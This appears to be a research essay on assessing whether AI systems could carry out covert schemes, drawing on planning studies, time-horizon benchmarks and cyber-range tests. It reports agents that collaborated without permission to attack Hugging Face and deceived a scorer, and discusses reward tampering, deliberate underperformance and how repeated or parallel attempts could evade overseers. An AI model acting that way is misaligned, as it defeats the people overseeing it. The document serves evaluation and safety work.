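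One argument in online discussions of AI takeover also starts from chess. Human players tend to stick with one line of attack, while chess engines seem to change goals from move to move. An army needs a simple grand strategy because thousands of people have to coordinate around it. An AI with a much larger working memory could do without one, because it could keep track of a thousand plans and advance whichever looked best at the time. A poor score for writing one long plan would then mainly show that the AI doesn't work the way human organisations do.

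One reply is that this only works if planning takes little effort, which may not be true of language-model agents. They are particularly bad at planning over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first AI systems able to do serious harm might therefore need an unusual amount of effort to make good plans, and so make fewer of them than people would.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, provide some support for this reply. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, explore a network of locations and play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Across runs, the model never planned, planned at every step, or planned at fixed intervals. In both settings it did best at an intermediate frequency. When it replanned at every step while exploring, it doubled back more than under any other schedule. The effect of planning frequency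 differed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a text adventure, but an intermediate frequency worked best there too.

Their explanation is that replanning makes behaviour unstable, at a cost they write as:

instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. The formula is conceptual rather than measured, but it explains why chess engines can change plans often without much harm. If the plans are perfect, the penalty is zero however often the agent replans. At a quality of 0.5, the penalty for each change of plan is five times as large as at 0.9. So constant replanning suits strong planners but not the uneven model, which plans poorly.

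The weakness may not last, though. Training got the models to plan only when necessary, which instructions alone didn't do reliably. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter (0.387 against 0.379) while producing 85% less text.

### Why chess engines can change their minds

A chess engine that seems to switch goals between moves is still planning. Before every move, a conventional engine searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. Its goals seem to change because it repeats this search every turn. It plans extremely well within its game, so it is a poor example of breadth making up for bad planning.

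Search works this well because the engine has the exact rules and the full board position, and can simulate a move without playing it. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a program learning a game can also return to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible in the real world. Being able to go back matters especially for learning long strategies. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt gets through 20 steps 36% of the time, but through 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. A learner that gets feedback only at the end will learn almost nothing from most long attempts.

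Critics of the analogy add that nobody has a reliable way to score a real-world plan before carrying it out. A program that could predict how people and institutions would react to each step would already have most of the ability in question. This objection is much stronger for plans that depend on what a particular manager will believe than for work inside a computer, where an agent can often run a program in a test copy, see what happens and start again.

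Imperfect scoring doesn't make breadth useless, however. Suppose an agent's candidate plans have a 50% chance of success on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent estimates each plan's chance, with errors unrelated to the plan's quality, and picks the one that looks best. On average, with normally distributed values, it gets:

| Standard deviation of the errors | True chance, best-looking of 10 plans | True chance, best-looking of 1,000 plans | What the agent believes about the latter |
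|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 58% | 66% | 66% |
| 5 points | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 10 points | 53% | 57% | 86% |

Going from ten plans to a thousand always helps, by about 8 points with perfect estimates but only 4 with the worst ones. The worst estimates also leave the agent badly overconfident, because the plan that looks best is usually one it has overrated. With those estimates, an agent that waits until it is 85% sure of getting away with something would act on a plan that fails 43% of the time. Breadth therefore doesn't help much unless the agent can judge plans well, which is a large part of planning.

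Secrecy also makes it harder to change plans. A schemer that has told a colleague one story to prepare for one plan can't simply switch to another plan that requires a different story. If it leaves many plans half-finished, it has many stories to keep consistent. Chess players don't have this problem, because the current position contains nearly everything they need to know, whatever the reasons for earlier moves.

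An experiment could test whether breadth still helps an agent that can't undo its mistakes. Evaluators would give the agent a harmless project with many possible approaches and let it return to saved states in only some runs. If exploring more approaches helps only when the agent can go back, breadth can replace planning on a test server that can be reset, but not in a live company.

### Getting the plan from someone else

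One argument about AI risk holds that a catastrophe requires great ability and strategic planning, but that these can come from different parts of a combined system of people and machines, so the model itself doesn't have to do the planning. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had no strategy of its own because people had done the planning. A far more capable AI that plans badly could be dangerous in the same way, and it might be developed years before one that plans well.

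There is evidence that outside plans can extend what an agent does. None of the agents that Paglieri and colleagues trained ever finished Crafter by collecting diamonds on its own, but one did when a person wrote its plans. Only the agent trained in both stages, first on examples of planning and then by trial and error in the game, followed plans reliably enough. Following someone else's plan is also a skill, and a model that loses track of its task after an hour may do so no matter who wrote the plan.

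A model could also use planning software. The conventional programs that Corrêa and colleagues tested solve some of the problems within seconds on an ordinary processor, so a model with access to one wouldn't need to be good at that kind of search. But someone must first describe the problem in a formal language, and this step easily goes wrong. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, adding constraints to the problems reduced the success rate of each of the four models that wrote such descriptions by at least two thirds.

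The model, or whoever runs it, must also know when to hand a problem over. Debnath and colleagues found that a simple calculation from conventional planning can rank problems by the length of their shortest solution, with an average correlation of 0.93. But this ranking doesn't identify which problems a given model will fail, because changing the words in a problem affected the model's success without changing the length of any solution.

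If a person or program supplies the plan, the model may not be the one scheming. That depends mainly on whose goal the plan serves and who is hiding it.

| Arrangement | Whose goal | Is this model scheming? |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans a crime and uses the model to carry it out | The person's | No, this is misuse |
| An accomplice plans on the model's behalf | The model's | Yes |
| Someone gives the model an ordinary plan without knowing what it is for | The model's | Yes |
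| The model passes a scheduling problem to a planning program | The model's | Yes |
| Another AI plans and gives the model instructions | The other AI's | No, unless it knowingly shares the goal |

Scheming must also be strategic, which sets a minimum for the middle three cases. A general still acts strategically when he adopts his staff's plan because of what it will achieve, but a model that follows instructions one at a time without knowing how they serve its goal does not. The model must understand the plan well enough to see why it should follow it, which takes a good deal less ability than devising the plan.

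The model must also get the plan without revealing its intent. If it asks its developer how to deceive them, it exposes itself, and a better plan wouldn't fix that. It can get some help without asking, because people routinely give AI agents project plans, schedules and lists of who is responsible for what. These would help more with a scheme that looks like ordinary work than with one that departs from it.

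A low planning score therefore gives little assurance against misuse, since the person who wants the harm can do the planning. It gives more assurance against scheming, but only if the deployed model can't get suitable plans elsewhere. An evaluator can check part of this by testing the model with and without the planning software and documents it will have in deployment.

### Whether long-term planning gives AI much of an advantage

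Barak and Edelman argue that skill at long-term planning brings little advantage, which would make all these substitutes matter less. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where others can judge the result on its own merits, from long-term goals, such as running a country, where nobody can be confident in a strategy until it has been tried. They expect AI to be far better than people at work on short-term goals but to have a much smaller advantage on long-term ones.

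Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one for tomorrow, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods until neither is more accurate than the seasonal average. If business and politics work like this, a strategy that depends on predicting several rounds of rivals' responses is mostly wasted effort. An AI engineer would then be a bigger improvement over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would be over a human one.

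They also cite cognitive scores from Swedish military entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence because boards don't choose executives by test score, and salaries reflect many things besides the quality of someone's plans. We also can't infer much from human scores about what abilities far outside the human range would be worth.

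The essay dates from the time of GPT-3 and describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models to reason, so that part of the argument is outdated, but the claim about chaos doesn't depend on it.

If extra planning skill brings little benefit, an uneven model that plans poorly is at little disadvantage to a strong planner. But even a strong planner won't do especially well, so any long campaign is less likely to succeed.

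How far this argument helps a weak planner depends on how weak it is. Barak and Edelman allow that matching simple rules of thumb takes some skill, and their argument is about what happens above that level. Suppose a months-long campaign succeeds 1% of the time with a planning score of 40, 10% with a score of 60 and 11% with a score of 90. Going from 60 to 90 adds almost nothing, as they would predict, but going from 40 to 60 makes success ten times as likely. The uneven model makes planning mistakes, such as doing next week's tasks in the wrong order, that would do damage even if the distant future were perfectly predictable.

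Another argument, which bears more directly on the chance of success, is that an AI seeking power would face people who have their own AI systems for writing software, finding security flaws and analysing data, whereas a chess engine plays against an unaided human. The uneven model's recall and speed would then give it less of an advantage, whether or not they make up for its weak planning, because the other side could have them too. People's AI tools help less against a scheme that nobody suspects, since people would not know to use them against it.

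A commenter in the online discussion of Barak and Edelman shares their doubts that AI will outwit humanity with brilliant long-range strategy, but argues that people could lose control anyway. A company might train a coding AI partly on what happens in the first hour after its code goes live. Even if the AI is no better than a person at long-term planning, or worse, it could learn to tamper with the measurements that determine its reward. If the company penalises only the tampering it notices, the AI may learn to tamper in ways that take longer to show. With similar systems throughout the economy, the measurements people rely on could gradually stop reflecting what is going on.

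One side argued that AI tampering could succeed only if companies overlooked a problem that hurt them. In its view, even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, and managers would react once failures cost them money. Managers would also have separate AI systems write and test code, each with its own measurable goal. The other side expected penalties to make AI systems look well behaved without making them so. If that is right, a good memory for what passes inspection may matter more than planning, because each act of tampering has to escape notice but doesn't have to fit into a months-long plan.

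## Whether speed, repetition and many copies can replace coherence

Carrying out a plan over weeks or months takes coherence, whoever made the plan. A coherent model keeps to one goal, doesn't act on things it has already found to be false, and keeps records that match what it did. The uneven model is weak at this, but it is very fast, can try the same thing many times, and can run as many copies at once.

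Speed alone doesn't help much, because the risk of a mistake depends on how many steps a task takes, not how long they take. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of losing track of its plan at each step and can't recover. It has about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps, however fast it works. Speed does help if the model spends the time it saves on checking its work. If rereading its records catches nine in ten mistakes, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 300 steps rises to about 74%. But the same model does the checking, so it will probably miss mistakes that come from its own misunderstandings, and checking ten times may find no more than checking once.

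### How long a task current systems can finish

The best-known figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

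METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It then had no figures for some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. For a model with poor coherence, taking fewer actions is better than taking each action faster, because it gives the model fewer chances to lose track of what it is doing.

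Time horizons reflect coherence to some extent. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. But an agent can also fail such a task because it doesn't know how to do one part of it, so a short horizon may not be due to a lack of coherence.

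The estimated 50% and 80% time horizons for Mythos Preview are enough to calculate the rest of the curve relating its success rate to task length. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the model would complete a task that takes a person four 40-hour weeks about one time in eight. If it were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the chance would be 28%. We can't tell from METR's current tasks which 50% horizon is closer to the true value, so these figures are an unreliable basis for predicting success in a months-long campaign.

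The curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, a schemer that must avoid even one visible mistake needs high reliability, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to secrecy than the 50% horizon.

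Real campaigns would also be messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

### Memory outside the model

Notes, saved files and summaries that replace the older part of a conversation can partly substitute for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like these "capability contortions", in which the system uses a strength to make up for an ability it lacks.

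Reynolds proposes measuring whether a system makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. An assessor would learn more from this than from a memory test about how much notes help, because a file stores mistakes as well as facts. Suppose a model wrongly notes that a manager is away until Monday. It will keep acting on the note until it notices that the manager has been answering emails. Keeping beliefs consistent therefore requires spotting when new evidence contradicts an old entry, as well as keeping records.

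Current models rely heavily on writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without doing so. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes, though this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The tests differ from METR's, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable. But a model with a three-minute horizon can't run a long campaign without writing some of its reasoning down, and the campaign then stays secret only if nobody reads what it wrote.

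### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations.

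| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the provider's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The higher scores also cost less to produce.

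The gap shows that changing how a system handles its context can turn a mediocre score into a nearly perfect one. The same model with different software around it did not have the inability that the 62.7% seemed to show. The table also suggests a second kind of compensation. In the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum more than triples the score, perhaps because each turn the model works out again what it can't remember. That explanation is incomplete, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

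OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's past reasoning and summarised old turns instead of deleting them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It says Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells the service with these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with it.

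This doesn't show that external memory replaces coherence. Most of what the provider's harness preserves is the model's own reasoning, so one could equally say that the standard harness removes something the model normally has. In effect, the comparison tests the removal of memory and doesn't measure how coherent Astra would be over a month with its memory intact. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games also have no one who punishes a player for looking suspicious.

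An assessor who has both scores should rely more on the one whose harness is closer to the deployed system. OpenAI keeps past reasoning and uses summaries in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so the higher score is the better guide for those products. Comparisons between models also need matching harnesses. According to TNW, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the provider's harness and the second from the standard one.

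### Trying again and again

A model that can't stay on course for long might make many short attempts instead. Suppose each attempt has a 0.05 chance of succeeding, a 0.02 chance of being caught by overseers, and a 0.93 chance of failing unnoticed. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real system.

Suppose first that the model makes one attempt after another until it succeeds or gets caught. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.05, on the second with 0.93 × 0.05, on the third with 0.93² × 0.05, and so on. The total is:

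0.05 × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.93) = 0.05 / 0.07 = 0.71

A model that nearly always fails therefore succeeds in the end 71% of the time, after about 14 attempts on average.

Now suppose that N copies each make one attempt at the same time. The chance that overseers catch none of them is 0.98^N. This includes the 0.93^N chance that no copy succeeds either, so the chance of at least one success with no copy caught is 0.98^N − 0.93^N. If overseers discover the attempts too late to undo a success, only the chance of at least one success matters, which is 1 − 0.95^N.

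| Attempts | One after another | At once, none caught | At once, discovery too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

If secrecy matters, the chance that simultaneous attempts succeed peaks at about 0.44 with about 25 copies and falls to 0.13 with 100, because somebody almost certainly catches at least one of them. If secrecy no longer matters after a success, more copies always raise the chance. An assessor therefore can't interpret the number of copies without knowing whether discovery would stop the harm.

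Repetition helps less where people notice failures. If an AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its chance of eventually succeeding is the chance of success on each attempt divided by the combined chance of success and capture on each attempt. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of eventual success would fall from 71% to 50% if overseers caught 5% of attempts instead of 2%, and to 20% if they caught 20%. If they caught every failed attempt, it would be 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

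### Copies fail together

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they share the same weaknesses. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would not help with the tasks it always fails.

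Suppose the average chance of success is still 0.05, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the task is of a kind the model completes half the time, and otherwise it never succeeds. With the same 0.02 chance of capture, a sequence of attempts now succeeds 9.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 / 0.52) instead of 71%. An average success rate hides this difference, but an evaluator can check for it by running each of several harmless tasks many times and reporting the results for each task separately.

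The two horizons for Mythos Preview also fit this pattern. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of a little over 5 hours. METR's estimate is about 3 hours, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

Attempts can also affect each other. If overseers discover one attempt, they become more alert, which makes the remaining copies less likely to succeed. But if the copies can tell each other what went wrong, later attempts may do better than earlier ones.

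### Dividing a long task into short ones

Repetition can replace coherence more directly if the long task breaks into short stages, because no copy then has to stay on course for longer than one stage. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a copy of the model completes each with probability 0.5. One copy working straight through succeeds 0.1% of the time. If five copies try each stage and someone keeps a good result, each stage succeeds 97% of the time and the whole project 73% of the time.

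This only works if the stages can be separated and something can recognise a good result. METR's debugging example is hard to split up this way, because each repair depends on remembering what earlier repairs revealed. The need for secrecy adds to the difficulty. If overseers catch each attempt with probability 0.02, a stage with five simultaneous copies succeeds unnoticed 88% of the time, and all ten stages do so only 27% of the time. Trying one copy at a time and stopping as soon as a stage succeeds raises the ten-stage figure to 68%, because it exposes fewer attempts. These figures assume independence, so they overstate the schemer's chances.

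### What many agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, many agents worked together without permission during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

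Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability likely couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the result. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents near the end of their runs passed on what they knew, so the group could pursue an aim for longer than many of its members ran.

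This is the best available evidence that using many agents can make up for the limits of each one, but it has weaknesses. Nobody ran a single agent with the same total budget for comparison, so the conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that the agents doing the reading may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

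Running many agents also caused problems. Agents sometimes ignored each other's requests to wait, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. At one point a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and activity dropped sharply. Having many agents provides less redundancy when the group depends on a few coordinators.

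The agents' choices were also far from independent. Of 533 agents active during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined it. The same uniformity protected the group from informers. If each of 700 agents had even a 0.1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that at least one would do so was about 50%. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

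Only part of the incident clearly meets the definition of scheming. Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible, and many recognised that their methods were out of bounds. They worked strategically to deceive the automated scorer, which was part of the developer's own test, and this was scheming. The attack itself fits the definition less well. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, though they may have missed stronger cases. The incident therefore shows scheming against a scoring program over a few days, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such agents could keep a secret from attentive human overseers for months.

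### Whether early systems will make too many mistakes

An opposing view is that the first artificial general intelligence will be full of bugs. Developers correct a system's mistakes in the areas where they train and use it, so the political judgement of a system built to run a factory would go uncorrected. Taking over the world would require many steps that no system has practised, because there is no training set for secret global conspiracies. A system could therefore become able to attempt a takeover long before it could succeed, and people would see many failed attempts first.

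Critics reply that most of a system's bugs will already have been fixed by the time it is good enough to be useful, and that AI went from beating some good Go players to beating all of them within months. Defenders answer that Go programs could practise against themselves at machine speed. They argue that a conspiracy is more like driving than Go, and self-driving cars, which have to cope with freak events on real roads, took far longer than people expected.

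Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that advanced systems make many mistakes. In the Hugging Face incident, agents crashed their own runs with failed experiments and built confident theories on very little data. Even the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that helped Wijk and colleagues with their analysis made errors and poor judgement calls that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of them.

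But the agents broke into a major company's systems. Most of their mistakes ruined only one run out of hundreds, and the others continued. The incident fits the prediction that such attempts will fall short of their aim, since the investigators found no sign that the attack achieved it. It also shows that error-prone systems can do serious harm even if they ultimately fail. A mistake protects people only if it stops the whole effort or somebody notices it in time to stop the effort.

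Results on ARC-AGI-3 cast some doubt on the idea that AI systems do badly whenever they meet something new. Astra had to work out the games for itself, and at maximum effort with the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But these games are much more orderly than politics or business, so the result is weaker evidence against the argument about conspiracies than it would be against an argument about unfamiliar software.

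Another objection is that a patient system would avoid steps it expected to get wrong. That requires it to know its own weaknesses, and the agents in the incident were inconsistent about this. One abandoned an experiment after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. Another guessed the timing of an event from minimal evidence and urged its peers to prepare for it, but the prediction was wrong.

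## Setting thresholds and choosing the evaluations that decide

Once an assessor has listed the functions of a scheme, the next step is to choose the tests that will settle the verdict. For each function, there are three questions to answer before looking at any scores:

1. Would the scheme fail if nothing performed this function?
2. Which of the model's skills could perform it, and which tools, people or other programs could do so in the planned deployment?
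3. Is there evidence that any of these skills has a floor?

The third question, whether a skill has a floor below which other strengths can't make up for its weakness, is the easiest to get wrong. People's need for a skill is no evidence that AI has such a floor. Without results from AI systems with very uneven abilities, the assessor should allow for the possibility that there is no floor.

If only one skill lets a model perform an indispensable function, a separate cut-off on that skill is enough. If the model can use several skills together, and experiments have shown how they combine, the assessor can use a combined score. Otherwise the assessor needs an end-to-end test, in which the model attempts the whole job with everything it will have in deployment. Most functions of a covert campaign probably need this test, because researchers know little about how recall and planning combine.

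| Structure | Decisive result | What one low score proves | Measure superhuman strengths? | What would overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable function, one skill can perform it | That skill's score against its own cut-off | Inability | No | Improvement in the skill, or a tool that performs the function |
| Indispensable function, other skills help only above a floor | The weak skill's score against the floor, then a combined score | Inability if below the floor, otherwise little | Only if the weak skill is above the floor | Evidence of a lower floor, or a stronger substitute |
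| Indispensable function, several possible performers, no known floor | End-to-end test of the function | Very little | Yes, by letting the model use them in the test | One substitute that works |
| Several functions, any one is enough | The best result among them | That one route is closed | Yes, for every route | A route that nobody listed |
| Unknown | End-to-end test of a harmless version of the whole scenario | Very little | Yes, by letting the model use them in the test | Success with more time or better tools |

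### What a low score proves

A low score supports an inability argument only if the failing functions form a cut set and the test would have shown the ability if the model had it. The second condition often fails because the test ends too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more text to work with than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens (word fragments) on a set of hard mathematics problems increased the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. On two software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already generous, the gain was at most 1.3 points. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models, so adding 12 points to every score would be a mistake. The assessor has to raise the limit on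 the test in question and see whether the score keeps rising.

Time limits can be just as misleading. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, but its median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures.

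The assessor also has to decide what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a run as successful if any answer was right, which raised success rates by 6 to 17 points over counting only the first answer. That method is right if a schemer can fail repeatedly without consequences, but the first answer is a better guide if the first visible mistake would end the scheme.

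A few failed runs don't prove much either. A model that succeeds in none of ten independent runs could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a success to bring that upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Testing everything this thoroughly would be expensive, so the assessor should concentrate on the functions that could change the verdict. AISI's optstop tool works similarly, running more tests where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

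A model might also fail on purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model held anything back. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of increasingly capable models and investigating any score that unexpectedly drops or stops rising. That helps only if the models are comparable and the ability normally improves smoothly.

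### What end-to-end tests catch and what they hide

Tests of hacking ability offer some of the best comparisons between component tests and end-to-end tests. They don't measure scheming, because the testers tell the models to attack, but they show how well single skills predict success at a long operation.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the two models had scored about the same on AISI's easier single-skill tests. Harder single-skill tests do distinguish Mythos Preview from some other models.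 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on expert tasks of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. So Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 scored alike partly because the easier tests had become too easy.

Component tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix errors they have caused. The company concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but the failures it describes would make such tests overestimate what a model can do. When a model compensates for a weakness, component tests underestimate it. AISI built Zero Energy without a deliberate way in, and the two Astra models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. A test of whether they could use a particular existing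 tool would have missed this.

An end-to-end test captures such substitutes without anyone having to think of them first, but only if it includes all the functions that matter. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a set-up error that started the models further inside the Zero Energy network than AISI intended. Their success is therefore little evidence that they could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network also had no human defenders, so the result is weak evidence about schemes that must stay secret from attentive people.

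It is also hard to tell from end-to-end results which improvement would change them. A model might finish 3 runs in 10 because it is slightly unreliable at all 32 steps, or because it is perfect at 31 and usually fails the other one. A test's name can also mislead readers about which skill the model lacks. Mythos Preview at first couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking the equipment.

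The assessor can learn more about what limits a model by recording where its runs stop and then supplying one missing function at a time. Suppose a model finishes 7% of projects on its own, 10% when someone gives it a sound plan, and 70% when someone keeps it on course. Better planning would then matter much less than better coherence. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends building harder tests of single tasks alongside tests of whole operations, and this is a good reason to do so.

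### What the two errors cost

An assessor who wrongly treats a requirement as strict gives false assurance, because the model can do something the assessor has ruled out. An assessor who wrongly assumes that strengths can compensate for weaknesses raises a false alarm, and the developer delays or restricts a harmless model. Further testing can often correct a false alarm, but false assurance removes the reason for further testing, so the mistake may be discovered only when the model causes harm.

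A simple calculation shows how much certainty the assessor needs. Let A be the cost of restricting the model, M the expected loss from releasing a model that can scheme, and p the chance that this model can. If restrictions prevent the harm, releasing the model has an expected cost of p × M and restricting it costs A. The developer should therefore release it only if:

p < A / M

M is less than the cost of a disaster, because a model that can scheme may never do so. The illustrative figures used earlier were a 10% chance that a capable model schemes and a 20% chance that disaster follows if it does, which make M 2% of the cost of a disaster. If a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the restrictions, M is 20 times A, and the developer should release the model only if p is below 5%.

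Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that nothing can substitute for a skill the model lacks, and thinks the model has a 50% chance of being able to use a substitute if one exists. Then p is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so 90% confidence in the weakest-link reading isn't quite enough to justify releasing the model. If M were 100 times A, the assessor would have to be more than 98% sure.

The same limit determines how far below the required level a score must be. Suppose the best estimate is that a function needs a skill level of 50, and that errors in this estimate and in the test have a combined standard deviation of 10 points. With normally distributed errors, the cut-offs are:

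| M divided by A | Highest acceptable p | Safety margin | Cut-off for the measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 13 | 37 |
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 34 |
| 100 | 1% | 23 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 31 | 19 |

The margin grows slowly with the harm from a disaster, so a rough estimate of that harm is enough. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in broad bands, such as powers of ten, with an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. The table includes no such buffer, and it is least reliable in the last row, where the margin depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. Reducing the uncertainty from a standard deviation of 10 points to 5 would shrink the margin for a ratio of 20 from 16 points to 8, and the developer could release more harmless models without accepting more risk.

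### How fast a weak link can strengthen

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version from a later stage of training) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. If all 32 steps are equally reliable and independent, and r is the chance of completing one step, then:

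r³² = 0.3, so r = 0.3^(1/32) = 96.3%

r³² = 0.6, so r = 0.6^(1/32) = 98.4%

An improvement of about 2 percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the completion rate, but a component test would easily miss it. On a test of 100 single-step questions, the older checkpoint would make about four mistakes and the newer one about two, a difference that could well be due to chance. Yet in a campaign of 200 such steps, the completion rate would rise from about 0.05% to 4%.

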